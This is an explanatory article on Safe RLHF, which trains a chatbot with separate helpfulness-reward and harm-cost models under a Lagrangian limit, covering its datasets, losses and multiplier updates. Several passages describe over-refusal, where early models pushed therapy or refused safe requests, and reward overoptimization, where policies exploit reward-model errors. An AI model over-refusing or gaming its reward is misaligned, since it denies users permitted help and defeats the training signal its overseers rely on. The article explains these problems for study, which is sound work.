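# Safe RLHF: Separate Helpfulness Rewards and Harm Costs under a Lagrangian Constraint

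## Reward models, how they fail, and constrained optimization

Safe RLHF trains a language model to answer helpfully while keeping the harm in its answers under a set limit. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way of fitting a chatbot to people's judgements of its answers. Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University introduced Safe RLHF in a 2023 paper of the same name and tested it on a model with 7 billion parameters. The method combines ordinary RLHF, which trains the model to maximize a score, with constrained optimization, which maximizes one quantity while keeping another under a cap.

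### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model responds to a prompt x by generating a response y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce many different responses, each with probability π(y|x). In reinforcement learning, π is called a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. RLHF changes these probabilities in three steps, which OpenAI described for its InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

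Training starts with supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample prompts, about 13,000 prompts in OpenAI's case, and the model learns to imitate them. The resulting model usually serves later as the reference policy, π_ref. Imitation is limited because good answers are expensive to write. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) also points out that qualities such as tone or harmlessness seldom have one correct answer that a person could write down. People can compare two answers more easily than they can write a good one.

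So in the next step people compare. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. A reward model, r(x,y), then learns to reproduce the choices. It is itself a language model, with the output layer that predicts the next token replaced by one that returns a single number. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

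P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 0.5. Since σ(2.0 − 0.5) is about 0.82, the model predicts that people will choose A 82% of the time. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. If the annotator picks A, the loss is 0.20 and the two scores move slightly further apart. If the annotator picks B, the loss is 1.70 and the scores move towards each other, with a push more than four times as strong (0.82 against 0.18). The formula allows for disagreement among annotators because it predicts probabilities; OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. But it assumes that all annotators share one underlying scale, which Liu and colleagues count among the weaknesses of the approach.

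A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 10 to both would not change its predictions. The zero point is therefore arbitrary. This is harmless when the aim is to maximize reward, but a limit on harm requires a meaningful zero point, which is why Safe RLHF also trains its cost model on labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe.

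The last step is reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It limits ("clips") how far the probabilities can move in a single update, and a second network estimates the expected score so that the updates respond to answers that beat expectations and not to noise. What PPO maximizes is not the score alone:

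average r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy. It is zero when the two agree and grows as the trained model favours answers that the reference policy would rarely give. The KL coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement, so a smaller β means stronger optimization of the reward. For a given prompt, the optimal policy gives each response probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). If the reference policy chooses evenly between the earlier answers scored 2.0 and 0.5, the trained model picks the better one 82% of the time with β = 1 and about 95% of the time with β = 0.5.

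### Overoptimization

A reward model approximates human judgement from a limited set of comparisons, and some of its scores are wrong. These errors do little damage while the language model gives its usual answers. But reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, including those whose scores are too high, so these become more common as training continues. The reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization.

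A toy case in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the mechanism visible. A model can give three answers, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature. Let the third answer have the spurious feature in full (a value of 1) and the others not at all. The rewards come to 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest, though the reference policy hardly ever gives it. The formula for the ideal policy then yields:

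| Policy | Share of worst answer | Average reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Trained, β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Trained, β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Moderate training helps because the better of the two common answers gets the higher reward. Heavy training ruins the model, but the reward column doesn't show this.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive at the scale they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide the labels instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels. As they optimized against the proxies, the gold score rose and then fell. With best-of-n sampling (draw n answers, keep the one with the highest proxy score), the gold score followed d · (a − b·d),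 where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. That curve peaks at d = a/(2b). They had guessed its form from data up to n = 1,000, and it still held up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores.

Gao and colleagues found the same gold score with the KL penalty as without it at any given distance from the starting model, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings, but it is still awkward for anyone who relies on β alone to prevent exploitation.

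How far a policy can safely be optimized against a reward model depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, varying the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. They also proved, for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that the achievable gain grows no faster than the square root of the KL budget or of log M, whichever is smaller. Their measured peaks fit the square root of log M closely, although plain log M fits nearly as well for the smallest proxy. Either way, more data helps only a little, since a 500-fold increase in comparisons raises the square root of log M by only about 40%. The labels came from a model, and the optimization only selected or reweighted sampled answers,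 so the law still needs to be tested with human preferences and full policy training.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives the two usual explanations for the inflated scores. Training may drive the policy towards responses unlike any in the comparison data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable, or the reward model may have learned a spurious pattern from the data itself. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example of the second, a reward model that had come to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Collecting fresh comparisons on the trained model's own answers and refitting the reward model slows the decline, but the gain shrinks with each round, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

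An imperfect reward model does not have to fail in this way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates every true reward by the same constant. This proxy still ranks all answers correctly, so no amount of optimization against it does harm. Failure depends on whether the errors favour the kind of answer that training can find.

### Why helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

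So far r has been a single score for overall quality, but helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. Dai and colleagues use the example "How to become a serial killer", where one response gives a full, well-organised answer and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. The full answer is more helpful, but it is also more harmful. An annotator who must pick one overall winner has to decide how much each quality counts, and the label doesn't record that decision. OpenAI faced the same conflict with InstructGPT. It told labellers to prioritise helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

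*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) shows how sharply helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. Anthropic trained preference models (its name for reward models) on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A model trained only on helpfulness scored far below chance on harmlessness, and the reverse was also true, which means that each model had learned to prefer the wrong answer on the other kind of comparison. Larger models coped better with mixed data.

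The same project also over-optimized for harmlessness. Some of its early chatbots recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Anthropic traced this to its data, in which crowdworkers had marked the more harmful of two responses. The model could learn from these comparisons what to avoid, but little about how to answer a dangerous request well. Replying "I can't answer that" was enough for a very high score and was much easier to learn than being useful. Any method that penalizes harm has to address over-refusal, in which the model declines requests it could have answered safely.

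More recently, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on helpful data, harmless data or both. Of the test items that at least one single-purpose model got right, the mixed models got 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. This comparison is strict, because two models with opposite leanings will between them get many items right just because one leans the right way, and the models were of GPT-2's generation or similar size. Still, even when a mixed model chose correctly, its scores were closer to zero, which gives a policy a weaker training signal.

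Safety and usefulness can conflict on a dangerous prompt, but not every gain in safety has to reduce usefulness. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) covers 21 language models and finds almost no correlation (r = −0.032) between how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones. Some models do well on one measure and badly on the other, and some do fairly well on both. Comparing models with different makers and training cannot show what happens to one model as its training puts more emphasis on safety, but it suggests there is room to improve on both measures.

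### Constraints and the price of a limit

Anthropic's paper contains the remark that "in many cases harmlessness acts as a constraint on helpfulness". Reinforcement learning has a formal object for this. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a rule for how each action leads to the next state, and a reward. A constrained Markov decision process, which *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits to Eitan Altman's work of 1999, adds one or more costs and a limit on each. Engineers have used it for electric grids, communication networks and robots. For a chatbot it shrinks to a single step: the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the problem reads

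maximize average r(x,y), subject to average c(x,y) ≤ τ,

where c(x,y) is a learned score for harm and τ is the cost threshold.

A factory that runs ten hours a day illustrates how to solve such a problem. An hour on its dirty process makes 10 units of output and 3 tonnes of pollution, and an hour on its clean process makes 6 units and 1 tonne. Without a pollution limit, it would run the dirty process all day, making 100 units and 30 tonnes. If a regulator caps pollution at τ = 20 tonnes, the best plan is to run each process for five hours, which makes 80 units and exactly 20 tonnes.

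The Lagrange multiplier, λ, reaches the same plan by way of a price. Instead of forbidding pollution above the cap, charge the factory λ units of output per tonne:

output − λ · (pollution − τ).

At λ = 1 a dirty hour is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and a clean hour 6 − 1 = 5, so the factory runs dirty all day and breaks the cap. At λ = 3 a dirty hour is worth 1 and a clean hour 3. The factory runs clean all day, makes only 60 units, and leaves half its allowance unused. At λ = 2 both are worth 4, and only at that price is the five-and-five plan among the best. (Every other mixture is equally good at λ = 2, so it takes the cap to settle which one to run.)

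Tightening the cap by one tonne, to 19, leaves the factory with 4.5 dirty hours and 5.5 clean ones, which make 78 units. Output falls by 2 units, which equals λ, because the multiplier at the solution measures how much output is lost when the limit is tightened by one unit. In general this holds only for small changes, since λ can change as the limit moves. *CLAUSE* (2025), which applies the idea to an AI system with budgets for search steps and tokens, states it as a derivative: λ is the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the limit loosens. If the cap were 30 tonnes or more, it would not bind, and λ would be zero.

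λ doesn't have to be known in advance, because it can be learned alongside the policy. The policy maximizes the reward minus λ times the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit, while λ is adjusted to minimize the same quantity. λ therefore rises when the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under, but never below zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a simulation of this method, again with a producer under a carbon budget. A learning algorithm without the constraint earned an average return of 257.8 and exceeded the budget, while one with an adjustable multiplier earned 178.4 and stayed within it. The multiplier started at zero and settled at about 1.40, about a sixth above the exact solution of 1.20.

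The alternative is to fix λ by hand and maximize r − λc, a common practice that *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) lists alongside adapting λ. In the factory example, where the right λ is 2, a guess of 1 gives a plan that breaks the cap, and a guess of 3 gives one that doesn't use all of it. For a language model, λ is likewise the amount of average helpfulness score the model must give up to lower its average harm score by one point. Because λ applies to the average, the method still allows a very harmful answer to one prompt if the answers to others are harmless enough, just as the factory may run dirty for five hours.

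Dai and colleagues had annotators judge helpfulness and harm separately, then fit a reward model r to the helpfulness judgements and a cost model c to the harm judgements. They trained the language model with PPO to maximize average r while keeping average c at or below τ, which they write as −d. A Lagrange multiplier that adjusts during training sets the weight on harm. They believed they were the first to combine constrained ("safe") reinforcement learning with RLHF.

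## Labelling helpfulness and harm separately and training the two models

The reward model and the cost model are trained on the same responses but on different judgements of them. For each prompt, Dai and colleagues sampled three to six responses from the language model they were training, and annotators judged these in two stages. The Peking University group had developed this procedure for an open dataset, which Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe in *BeaverTails*, along with the problems they had building it.

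### One label and two rankings

In the first stage, an annotator reads a question and an answer and checks the pair against 14 categories of harm: hate speech; discrimination; violence; financial crime and theft; privacy violation; drugs and weapons; non-violent unethical behaviour; sexual content; controversial politics; misinformation about ethics, law or safety; terrorism and organised crime; self-harm; animal abuse; and child abuse. The annotator marks the pair safe only if it poses no risk in any category.

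The safety label covers the question and the answer together, so a dangerous question doesn't make a pair unsafe if the answer removes the danger. An answer can also be wrong and still safe. In one example from the annotators' guidelines, the question is what happened on January 6th and the answer is a muddled account of a Ukrainian election. That pair is safe because the mistake has no bearing on anyone's safety, the law or morality. Telling a user that 4,000 mg of salt is fine to eat is unsafe, because the user might act on it. Agreeing with a prejudiced question is also unsafe, because the answer doesn't rebut the prejudice.

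In the second stage, the annotator sees all the responses to a prompt, with their safety labels, and ranks them once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. When ranking helpfulness, the annotator ignores safety, law and morality. Under the guidelines, "what is important is to get the job done", so a detailed plan for a crime ranks above a vague one. In the harmlessness ranking, safer responses come first, and every safe response must rank above every unsafe one. The two rankings can therefore be in opposite orders, as they are for the serial-killer question.

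Under the BeaverTails rules, a flat refusal counts as safe, but annotators had to rank it below a safe response that gives advice, facts or legal context. The cost model may therefore learn to score the two differently. Anthropic's early harmlessness data, by contrast, had favoured flat refusals.

### What the annotators found hard

At first, annotators judged safety and ranked the responses in a single stage. Ji, Liu and colleagues rejected every batch from the first two weeks, and much of the ranking data was unusable because the safety labels it depended on were wrong. Annotators and researchers disagreed most about whether an incorrect answer could count as harmless, and about how an assistant should handle subjects such as marijuana legalisation and gun control.

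Replacing the broad question "is this harmful?" with 14 narrow ones raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%. Over two months, agreement between annotators and researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The contractor chose 70 annotators from a pool of about 200, and each of the 70 had matched the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a test. Dai and colleagues still found that annotators had trouble with the idea of judging helpfulness separately from harm, so they wrote two guides with worked examples to explain it.

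In the larger BeaverTails release, annotators gave the same safe-or-unsafe label 81.68% of the time, but they agreed on which response was more helpful only 62.39% of the time and on which was more harmless only 60.91% of the time. Random guessing would give about 50% agreement on each, so the rankings are much noisier than the labels. Dai and colleagues report somewhat better agreement on their own data, at 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, compared with 61.65% when annotators gave one overall preference.

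The separation is also less complete than the scheme suggests. The rules tie the harmlessness ranking to the safety labels, and moral judgement can affect the helpfulness ranking even though no rule calls for it. In an example from the group's later dataset, a user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response explains how to route the money through an intermediary, while the other refuses and suggests a lawyer and a legal settlement. The dataset records the refusal as more helpful, although under the BeaverTails instructions the bribery advice should have ranked higher because it does what the user asked.

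### BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF

Ji, Liu and colleagues took their questions from public collections of red-team prompts, which are written to provoke harmful answers. Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions, generated the answers. The first BeaverTails release has one annotator per question-answer pair, and the second has an average of 3.34. The second release is often said to contain about 330,000 pairs, but that figure counts annotations, and there are just under 100,000 distinct pairs. More than half the pairs in each release are unsafe (57.32% and 55.36%), so the cost model has plenty of safe and unsafe examples to train on.

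Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, enlarged the collection and changed how they built it.

| Dataset | Prompts | Question-answer pairs | Comparisons | Harm categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-30k | 7,774 | 30,207 | 30,144 | 14 |
| BeaverTails-330k | 16,851 | 99,734 distinct, 333,963 annotations | 361,903 | 14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 44,600 | 265,000 | 166,800 | 19 |

Language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts in the newer dataset, and versions of Alpaca built on three generations of Llama answered the prompts. Annotators graded each unsafe prompt-answer pair as minor, moderate or severe harm. Before they decided, GPT-4 suggested labels and gave reasons. GPT-4 and the annotators agreed 82.3% of the time, close to the 83.8% agreement between annotators and researchers. The 82.3% figure is probably inflated, because the annotators could see GPT-4's suggestions.

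The definition of helpfulness also changed. BeaverTails annotators had to ignore correctness when ranking for helpfulness, whereas the PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines make accuracy the highest priority. Reward models trained on the two datasets therefore measure slightly different things. Ji, Hong and colleagues trained models with Safe RLHF on each dataset, and those trained on PKU-SafeRLHF won between 81% and 92% of direct comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. The datasets differ in size, prompts, answers and annotation method, so it's unclear which change mattered.

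Researchers still use PKU-SafeRLHF, in versions of different sizes. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) trains a safety reward model on it and reports its size as 83,400 comparisons. That is exactly half of 166,800, possibly because the larger total counts each pair twice, once for the separate rankings and once for a single overall preference. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses a 10,000-sample version, still to align Alpaca-7B.

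### The two losses

Dai and colleagues built both scoring models from LLaMA-7B, which is the same size as the language model they were training. The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. If annotators found y₁ more helpful than y₂, the loss for that pair is

−log σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)).

The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together. Let y₁ now be the response that annotators ranked as more harmful, and let s be +1 for a response they labelled unsafe and −1 for one they labelled safe. The loss for the pair is

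−log σ(c(x,y₁) − c(x,y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · c(x,y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · c(x,y₂)).

The ranking term pushes the more harmful response's score above the other's. Each classification term pushes one response's score above zero if it is unsafe and below zero if it is safe.

Suppose the cost model gives 1.5 to an unsafe response and −0.5 to a safe one. The gap is 2.0, so the ranking term is −log σ(2.0) = 0.127. The unsafe response adds −log σ(1.5) = 0.201. The safe one adds −log σ(0.5) = 0.474, because s = −1 turns its score of −0.5 into 0.5. The total is 0.802. More than half of this comes from the safe response, whose score is correctly negative but close to zero, so training will mostly push that score further down.

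### What a cost of zero means

Dai and colleagues show that the classification terms fit inside the Bradley–Terry model. They introduce an imaginary response y₀ on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. An unsafe response should be more harmful than y₀, and Bradley–Terry gives that outcome a probability of σ(c(x,y) − 0) = σ(c(x,y)). A safe response should be less harmful than y₀, and the probability of that is σ(−c(x,y)). Both cases have the form σ(s · c(x,y)), which is what the classification terms contain, so each safety label works as one more comparison, with y₀ as the other response.

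This comparison fixes the zero point of the cost scale. Adding 10 to both scores in the worked pair would leave the ranking term at 0.127, but the safe response would now score 9.5 and add 9.5 to the loss. The reward model's loss has no such comparison. In the second and third rounds of training, Dai and colleagues added a small penalty on the square of every score from both models, which draws reward scores towards zero. Zero is then roughly the middle of the reward scale, but it doesn't separate helpful answers from unhelpful ones.

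Under the Bradley–Terry model, a cost score also corresponds to a probability. A cost of 1.5 means a probability of about 82% that annotators would call the response unsafe, and −0.5 means about 38%. The score therefore reflects the model's confidence that a response is unsafe and the response's place in the harm rankings, but it doesn't directly measure how bad the consequences would be. A petty offence that every annotator marks unsafe could get a higher cost than a disastrous answer whose danger is hard to spot. PKU-SafeRLHF has severity grades, but the loss uses only the safe-or-unsafe labels and the rankings, so severity can affect the score only through the rankings.

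Ji, Hong and colleagues checked the zero point against human judgments. Annotators graded the safety of a set of answers, where 3 or lower meant unsafe, and the cost score crossed zero between grades 3 and 4. Some of the answers came from models outside the training data, which makes the result more reassuring. Zero still marks the line between safe and unsafe as this project defined it. Ji, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators came from similar cultural backgrounds, and their guidelines treat strong opinions on political topics as unsafe.

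Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the loss can give a safe response a positive cost, which classifies it as unsafe. When annotators rank two safe responses, the ranking term raises the cost of the less harmless one while the term for its safety label lowers it. In their toy example, the safest response has a cost of −0.9, and they count two ranking terms for every label because five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels. The other safe response then ends up with a cost of about +0.1.

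The outcome depends on how often each label is counted. The loss as Dai and colleagues print it includes the labels of both responses in every comparison, so a response that appears in four comparisons has its label counted four times. The ranking and label terms then have equal weight, and the response in the toy example settles at −0.45 (half of −0.9), however many comparisons there are. The two terms do conflict, and this pulls the costs of safe responses closer to zero, but the argument doesn't show that the loss itself puts them on the wrong side of zero.

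### How accurate the two models are

Dai and colleagues went through the whole procedure three times. In each round they generated new answers with the latest language model, had people annotate them, and trained a new reward model and a new cost model. From the second round they added prompts that their own researchers had written to break the model. They also trained one "unified" pair of models on balanced data from all three rounds, which they used only for evaluation. The test accuracies were:

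| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ranking | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
| Cost model, ranking | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Cost model, safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

(The BeaverTails paper reports the same first-round figures except for cost ranking, which it gives as 74.37%.)

Both models put about one pair in four in the wrong order. Much of this error is noise in the labels, because a model can't predict choices on which people disagree. If annotators are interchangeable and agree with one another at a rate A, no model can match a single annotator's choices more often than (1 + √(2A − 1))/2. At the agreement rates Dai and colleagues report, that ceiling is about 81% for helpfulness and 79% for harm, only a few points above what the models achieved. The calculation is rough, since the lower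 agreement rates in the large BeaverTails release would give ceilings of 75% and 73%, which the first-round models exceeded.

The fall in safety classification accuracy after the first round is harder to attribute to noise. The cost model put about one answer in 23 on the wrong side of zero in round one, and about one in seven in later rounds. Each round had its own models and test data, so the fall doesn't show an old cost model failing on new answers. More likely, the task became harder. Alpaca-7B's answers fell into two clearly separate groups, but a safety-trained model facing prompts chosen to elicit unsafe answers probably gives more borderline ones. If so, the cost model is less accurate in the later rounds, when the harm left to catch is subtle.

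An error rate of one in seven can do more damage than it would if the errors stayed random, because the language model trains against these scores. A harmful answer that wrongly gets a negative cost keeps its full helpfulness reward and also lowers the average cost, which makes room for other harmful answers under the limit. Suppose the limit is zero and the policy gives two harmful answers, one correctly scored at +2 and the other wrongly scored at −2. The average cost is zero, so the constraint counts as satisfied.

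The reward model does not penalise harm. Annotators ranked helpfulness without regard to it, and Ji, Liu and colleagues found no significant correlation between an answer's reward and its safety label. Good instructions for a crime can therefore receive a high reward, and only the cost model penalises them. The test accuracies were also measured on answers like those in the training data, before reinforcement learning moved the policy towards high-scoring ones. They are best read as starting accuracies, which is why Dai and colleagues collected fresh judgements in each round.

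Errors in the other direction cause over-refusal. A safe answer with a positive cost uses up the allowance, so training makes it less likely. Pandit and colleagues found such errors in the released Safe RLHF cost model, which gave unsafe scores to harmless answers containing words such as "dangerous" or "unethical", including one that refused to help and advised against the attempt. A policy trained against such scores could learn to avoid the words as well as the harm.

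### Using a plain safety classifier as the cost

A simpler design would drop the harm rankings and use an ordinary safety classifier, which only learns to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot had used classifiers in a similar role. Dai and colleagues tried using the classifier's logits (its raw outputs, before conversion to probabilities) as the cost, and found that this improved harmlessness far less than their cost model did. They explain that the rankings give training a direction and the labels determine when to stop. Without the labels, there would be no meaningful limit to check and no basis for adjusting the Lagrange multiplier, so the method would reduce to subtracting cost from reward at a fixed weight.

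Ji, Liu and colleagues report results for a version of the experiment with 14 classifiers, one per harm category, where the cost was either the average or the highest of the 14 probabilities. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Alpaca-7B.

| Cost signal | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Cost model trained on rankings and labels | 85.57% | 82.57% |
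| Highest classifier probability | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Average classifier probability | 69.43% | 59.07% |

The average does worst, which makes sense. If an answer is certainly harmful in one category and harmless in the other 13, its average probability is 1/14, or about 0.07, while its highest is 1. An answer that is mildly harmful in several categories could easily have a higher average. Ji, Liu and colleagues point out that the number of categories an answer falls into is a poor indicator of how harmful it is.

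Using the highest probability avoids that problem but still trails the trained cost model by 18 points on harmlessness, with GPT-4 as the only judge. A classifier's output levels off near 1 once an answer is clearly unsafe, so it can barely distinguish a bad answer from a worse one. Early in training, most of the useful comparisons are between such answers, and rankings show which is worse. Some of the gap might also come from tuning, because a probability can't fall below zero, and a cost limit that suits the trained model wouldn't suit the classifiers.

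Pandit and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They train their cost model on safe-or-unsafe labels alone, using 2,500 hand-labelled pairs, and report that it matches human judgement better than the Safe RLHF cost model. Unlike the classifiers in the ablation, theirs assigns one label to the whole answer, and its training data include harmless answers that contain alarming words. They also replace the Lagrange multiplier with a fixed penalty, and leave measuring how much each change improves the trained language model to future work.

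## Maximizing reward under an average-cost limit

A cost of zero marks the border between safe and unsafe, so the obvious rule is that no response may cost more than zero. Dai and colleagues begin with that rule:

maximize average r(x,y), subject to c(x,y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y that the model can give.

Safe RLHF doesn't train on the rule that every response must be safe, because reinforcement learning learns from samples and has no straightforward way to guarantee something about every response. A few hundred sampled answers give a fair estimate of an average, but they are very unlikely to include an answer that the model gives once in a million attempts. A language model also assigns some nonzero probability to every string of tokens, so the rule, taken literally, would fail if even one possible answer to one prompt were unsafe.

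In training, Dai and colleagues limit the average cost instead, requiring average c(x,y) ≤ τ. This gives only indirect control over how often harmful answers occur. With τ = 0, harmful answers are allowed as long as the negative costs of safe answers offset their positive costs. With τ = −3, the average cost can be no higher than that of an answer with about a 95% chance of being safe, since σ(3) ≈ 0.95. They used τ = 0 in the first round of training and τ = −3 in the next two.

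### The min-max problem

Write J_R for the average reward and J_C for the average cost minus τ, so that J_C is positive when the policy breaks the limit. The constrained problem then becomes

min over policies, max over λ ≥ 0, of [−J_R + λ · J_C].

If a policy exceeds the limit by 0.5, the term λ · 0.5 grows without bound as λ rises, so the inner maximum is infinite and the policy can't be the minimum. If a policy is under the limit, J_C is negative, so the inner maximum occurs at λ = 0 and equals −J_R. The min-max problem is therefore the same as the original one, because its solution is the policy with the highest reward among those within the limit.

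Safe RLHF alternates between small updates to the policy with λ fixed and small updates to λ with the policy fixed, because solving the inner maximization exactly for every candidate policy is infeasible.

### One training step

Each step starts with a batch of prompts. In the 2023 experiment, the model wrote two responses of up to 512 tokens for each prompt. The reward model and the cost model then each gave every finished response one score. PPO needs a reward for every token, so the last token receives the full score from each model and all earlier tokens receive zero.

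The KL penalty works differently, because it applies at every token. For each one, let k = −log(π/π_ref), which is negative when the trained policy favours the token more than the reference policy does. In their preprint, Dai and colleagues attach half of the penalty to the reward and half to the cost:

reward signal = r + (β/2) · k, and cost signal = c − (β/2) · k.

Departing from the reference policy thus lowers the reward and raises the cost. The reason for the split appears when the two signals are combined, with a weight of λ on cost and a division by 1 + λ:

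(reward signal − λ · cost signal) / (1 + λ) = (r − λc)/(1 + λ) + (β/2) · k.

The factor 1 + λ cancels in the KL term, so the strength of the KL penalty doesn't depend on λ. If the whole penalty were applied to the reward alone, it would shrink to a fifth of its size at λ = 4. The version published in 2024 applies the full β to both the reward and the cost. The factor still cancels, but the penalty is twice as strong for the same nominal β (0.1 in all three rounds).

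PPO doesn't use the raw signals. It uses advantages, which measure how much better or worse the outcome was than expected at that point in the response. Safe RLHF computes one advantage for reward and one for cost, and combines them in the same way:

combined advantage = (reward advantage − λ · cost advantage) / (1 + λ).

Suppose a response's reward is 2 higher than expected and its cost is 3 higher than expected. At λ = 1 the combined advantage is (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5, so training makes the response less likely. At λ = 0.5 it is (2 − 1.5)/1.5 ≈ +0.33, so training makes the same response more likely. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the two weights summing to one. Without this division, a λ of 10 would produce much larger updates at the same learning rate.

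The loss printed in the paper clips the reward and cost parts separately with the same formula. PPO's clipping removes the incentive to push a probability too far in the direction that raises a score. But training lowers the cost, and the same formula leaves the incentive to push a probability too far in the direction that lowers it. An implementation can avoid this problem by combining the advantages first and clipping once.

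Another term in the loss trains the policy to keep predicting the answers in its supervised training data. Dai and colleagues used Alpaca's instruction data because they had no access to LLaMA's pretraining text. They gave the term a weight of 8 in the first round, 2 in the second, and 1 in the third.

### Updating the multiplier

After the policy moves, λ follows. Single batches are noisy, so the algorithm keeps a moving average of recent costs, subtracts τ to get J_C, and applies

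ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α · λ(old) · J_C,

where α is the learning rate for λ. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive without any extra rule.

In the third round, λ starts at 1, α is 0.04 and τ is −3. If the moving average of cost is −1, then J_C = −1 − (−3) = 2. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the new logarithm is 0.04 · 1 · 2 = 0.08, and λ becomes e^0.08 ≈ 1.083. The average cost is on the safe side of zero but above the limit of −3, so the weight on harm relative to reward rises by about 8%. At an average cost of −5, J_C would be −2 and λ would fall to about 0.923.

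The extra factor of λ on the right-hand side makes the response to a violation depend on the current size of λ. If the violation stayed at 2, λ would pass 2 on the seventh update and 8 on the twelfth. But when λ is 0.05, a violation of 2 raises it by only 0.4% per update. If λ falls close to zero during a long safe stretch, it therefore recovers slowly when harmful answers return.

### The best policy for a given multiplier

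With λ fixed, the problem is ordinary RLHF with r − λc in place of the reward, and it has an exact solution. Take one prompt and write S(y) for r − λc. The aim is to choose probabilities π(y) that sum to one and maximize the average of S(y) minus β times the KL divergence. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) must satisfy

S(y) − β · [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1] + η = 0,

where η is a constant that enforces the sum. Solving for π(y) gives

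π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^((r − λc)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, put this policy back into the Lagrangian. What remains is a function of λ alone, the dual function:

g(λ) = β · average over prompts of log[ average over y from π_ref of e^((r − λc)/β) ] + λτ.

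For any λ, g(λ) is at least as high as the best value that a policy within the limit can reach, because the penalty term never lowers the value of such a policy. Minimizing g gives the lowest of these upper bounds. It equals the true optimum if at least one policy has an average cost strictly below τ, a requirement known as Slater's condition. The optimum can then be found by searching over the single number λ instead of over all possible policies.

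The slope of g is τ minus the average cost of π_λ. At a minimum with λ above zero, the slope is zero, so the average cost equals the limit. The second derivative is the variance of the cost among the answers to each prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. Since a variance can't be negative, the slope never falls as λ rises, and the average cost of π_λ never rises. This makes the right λ easy to find by repeatedly halving an interval. Chittepu and colleagues use this method to set λ without training the language model.

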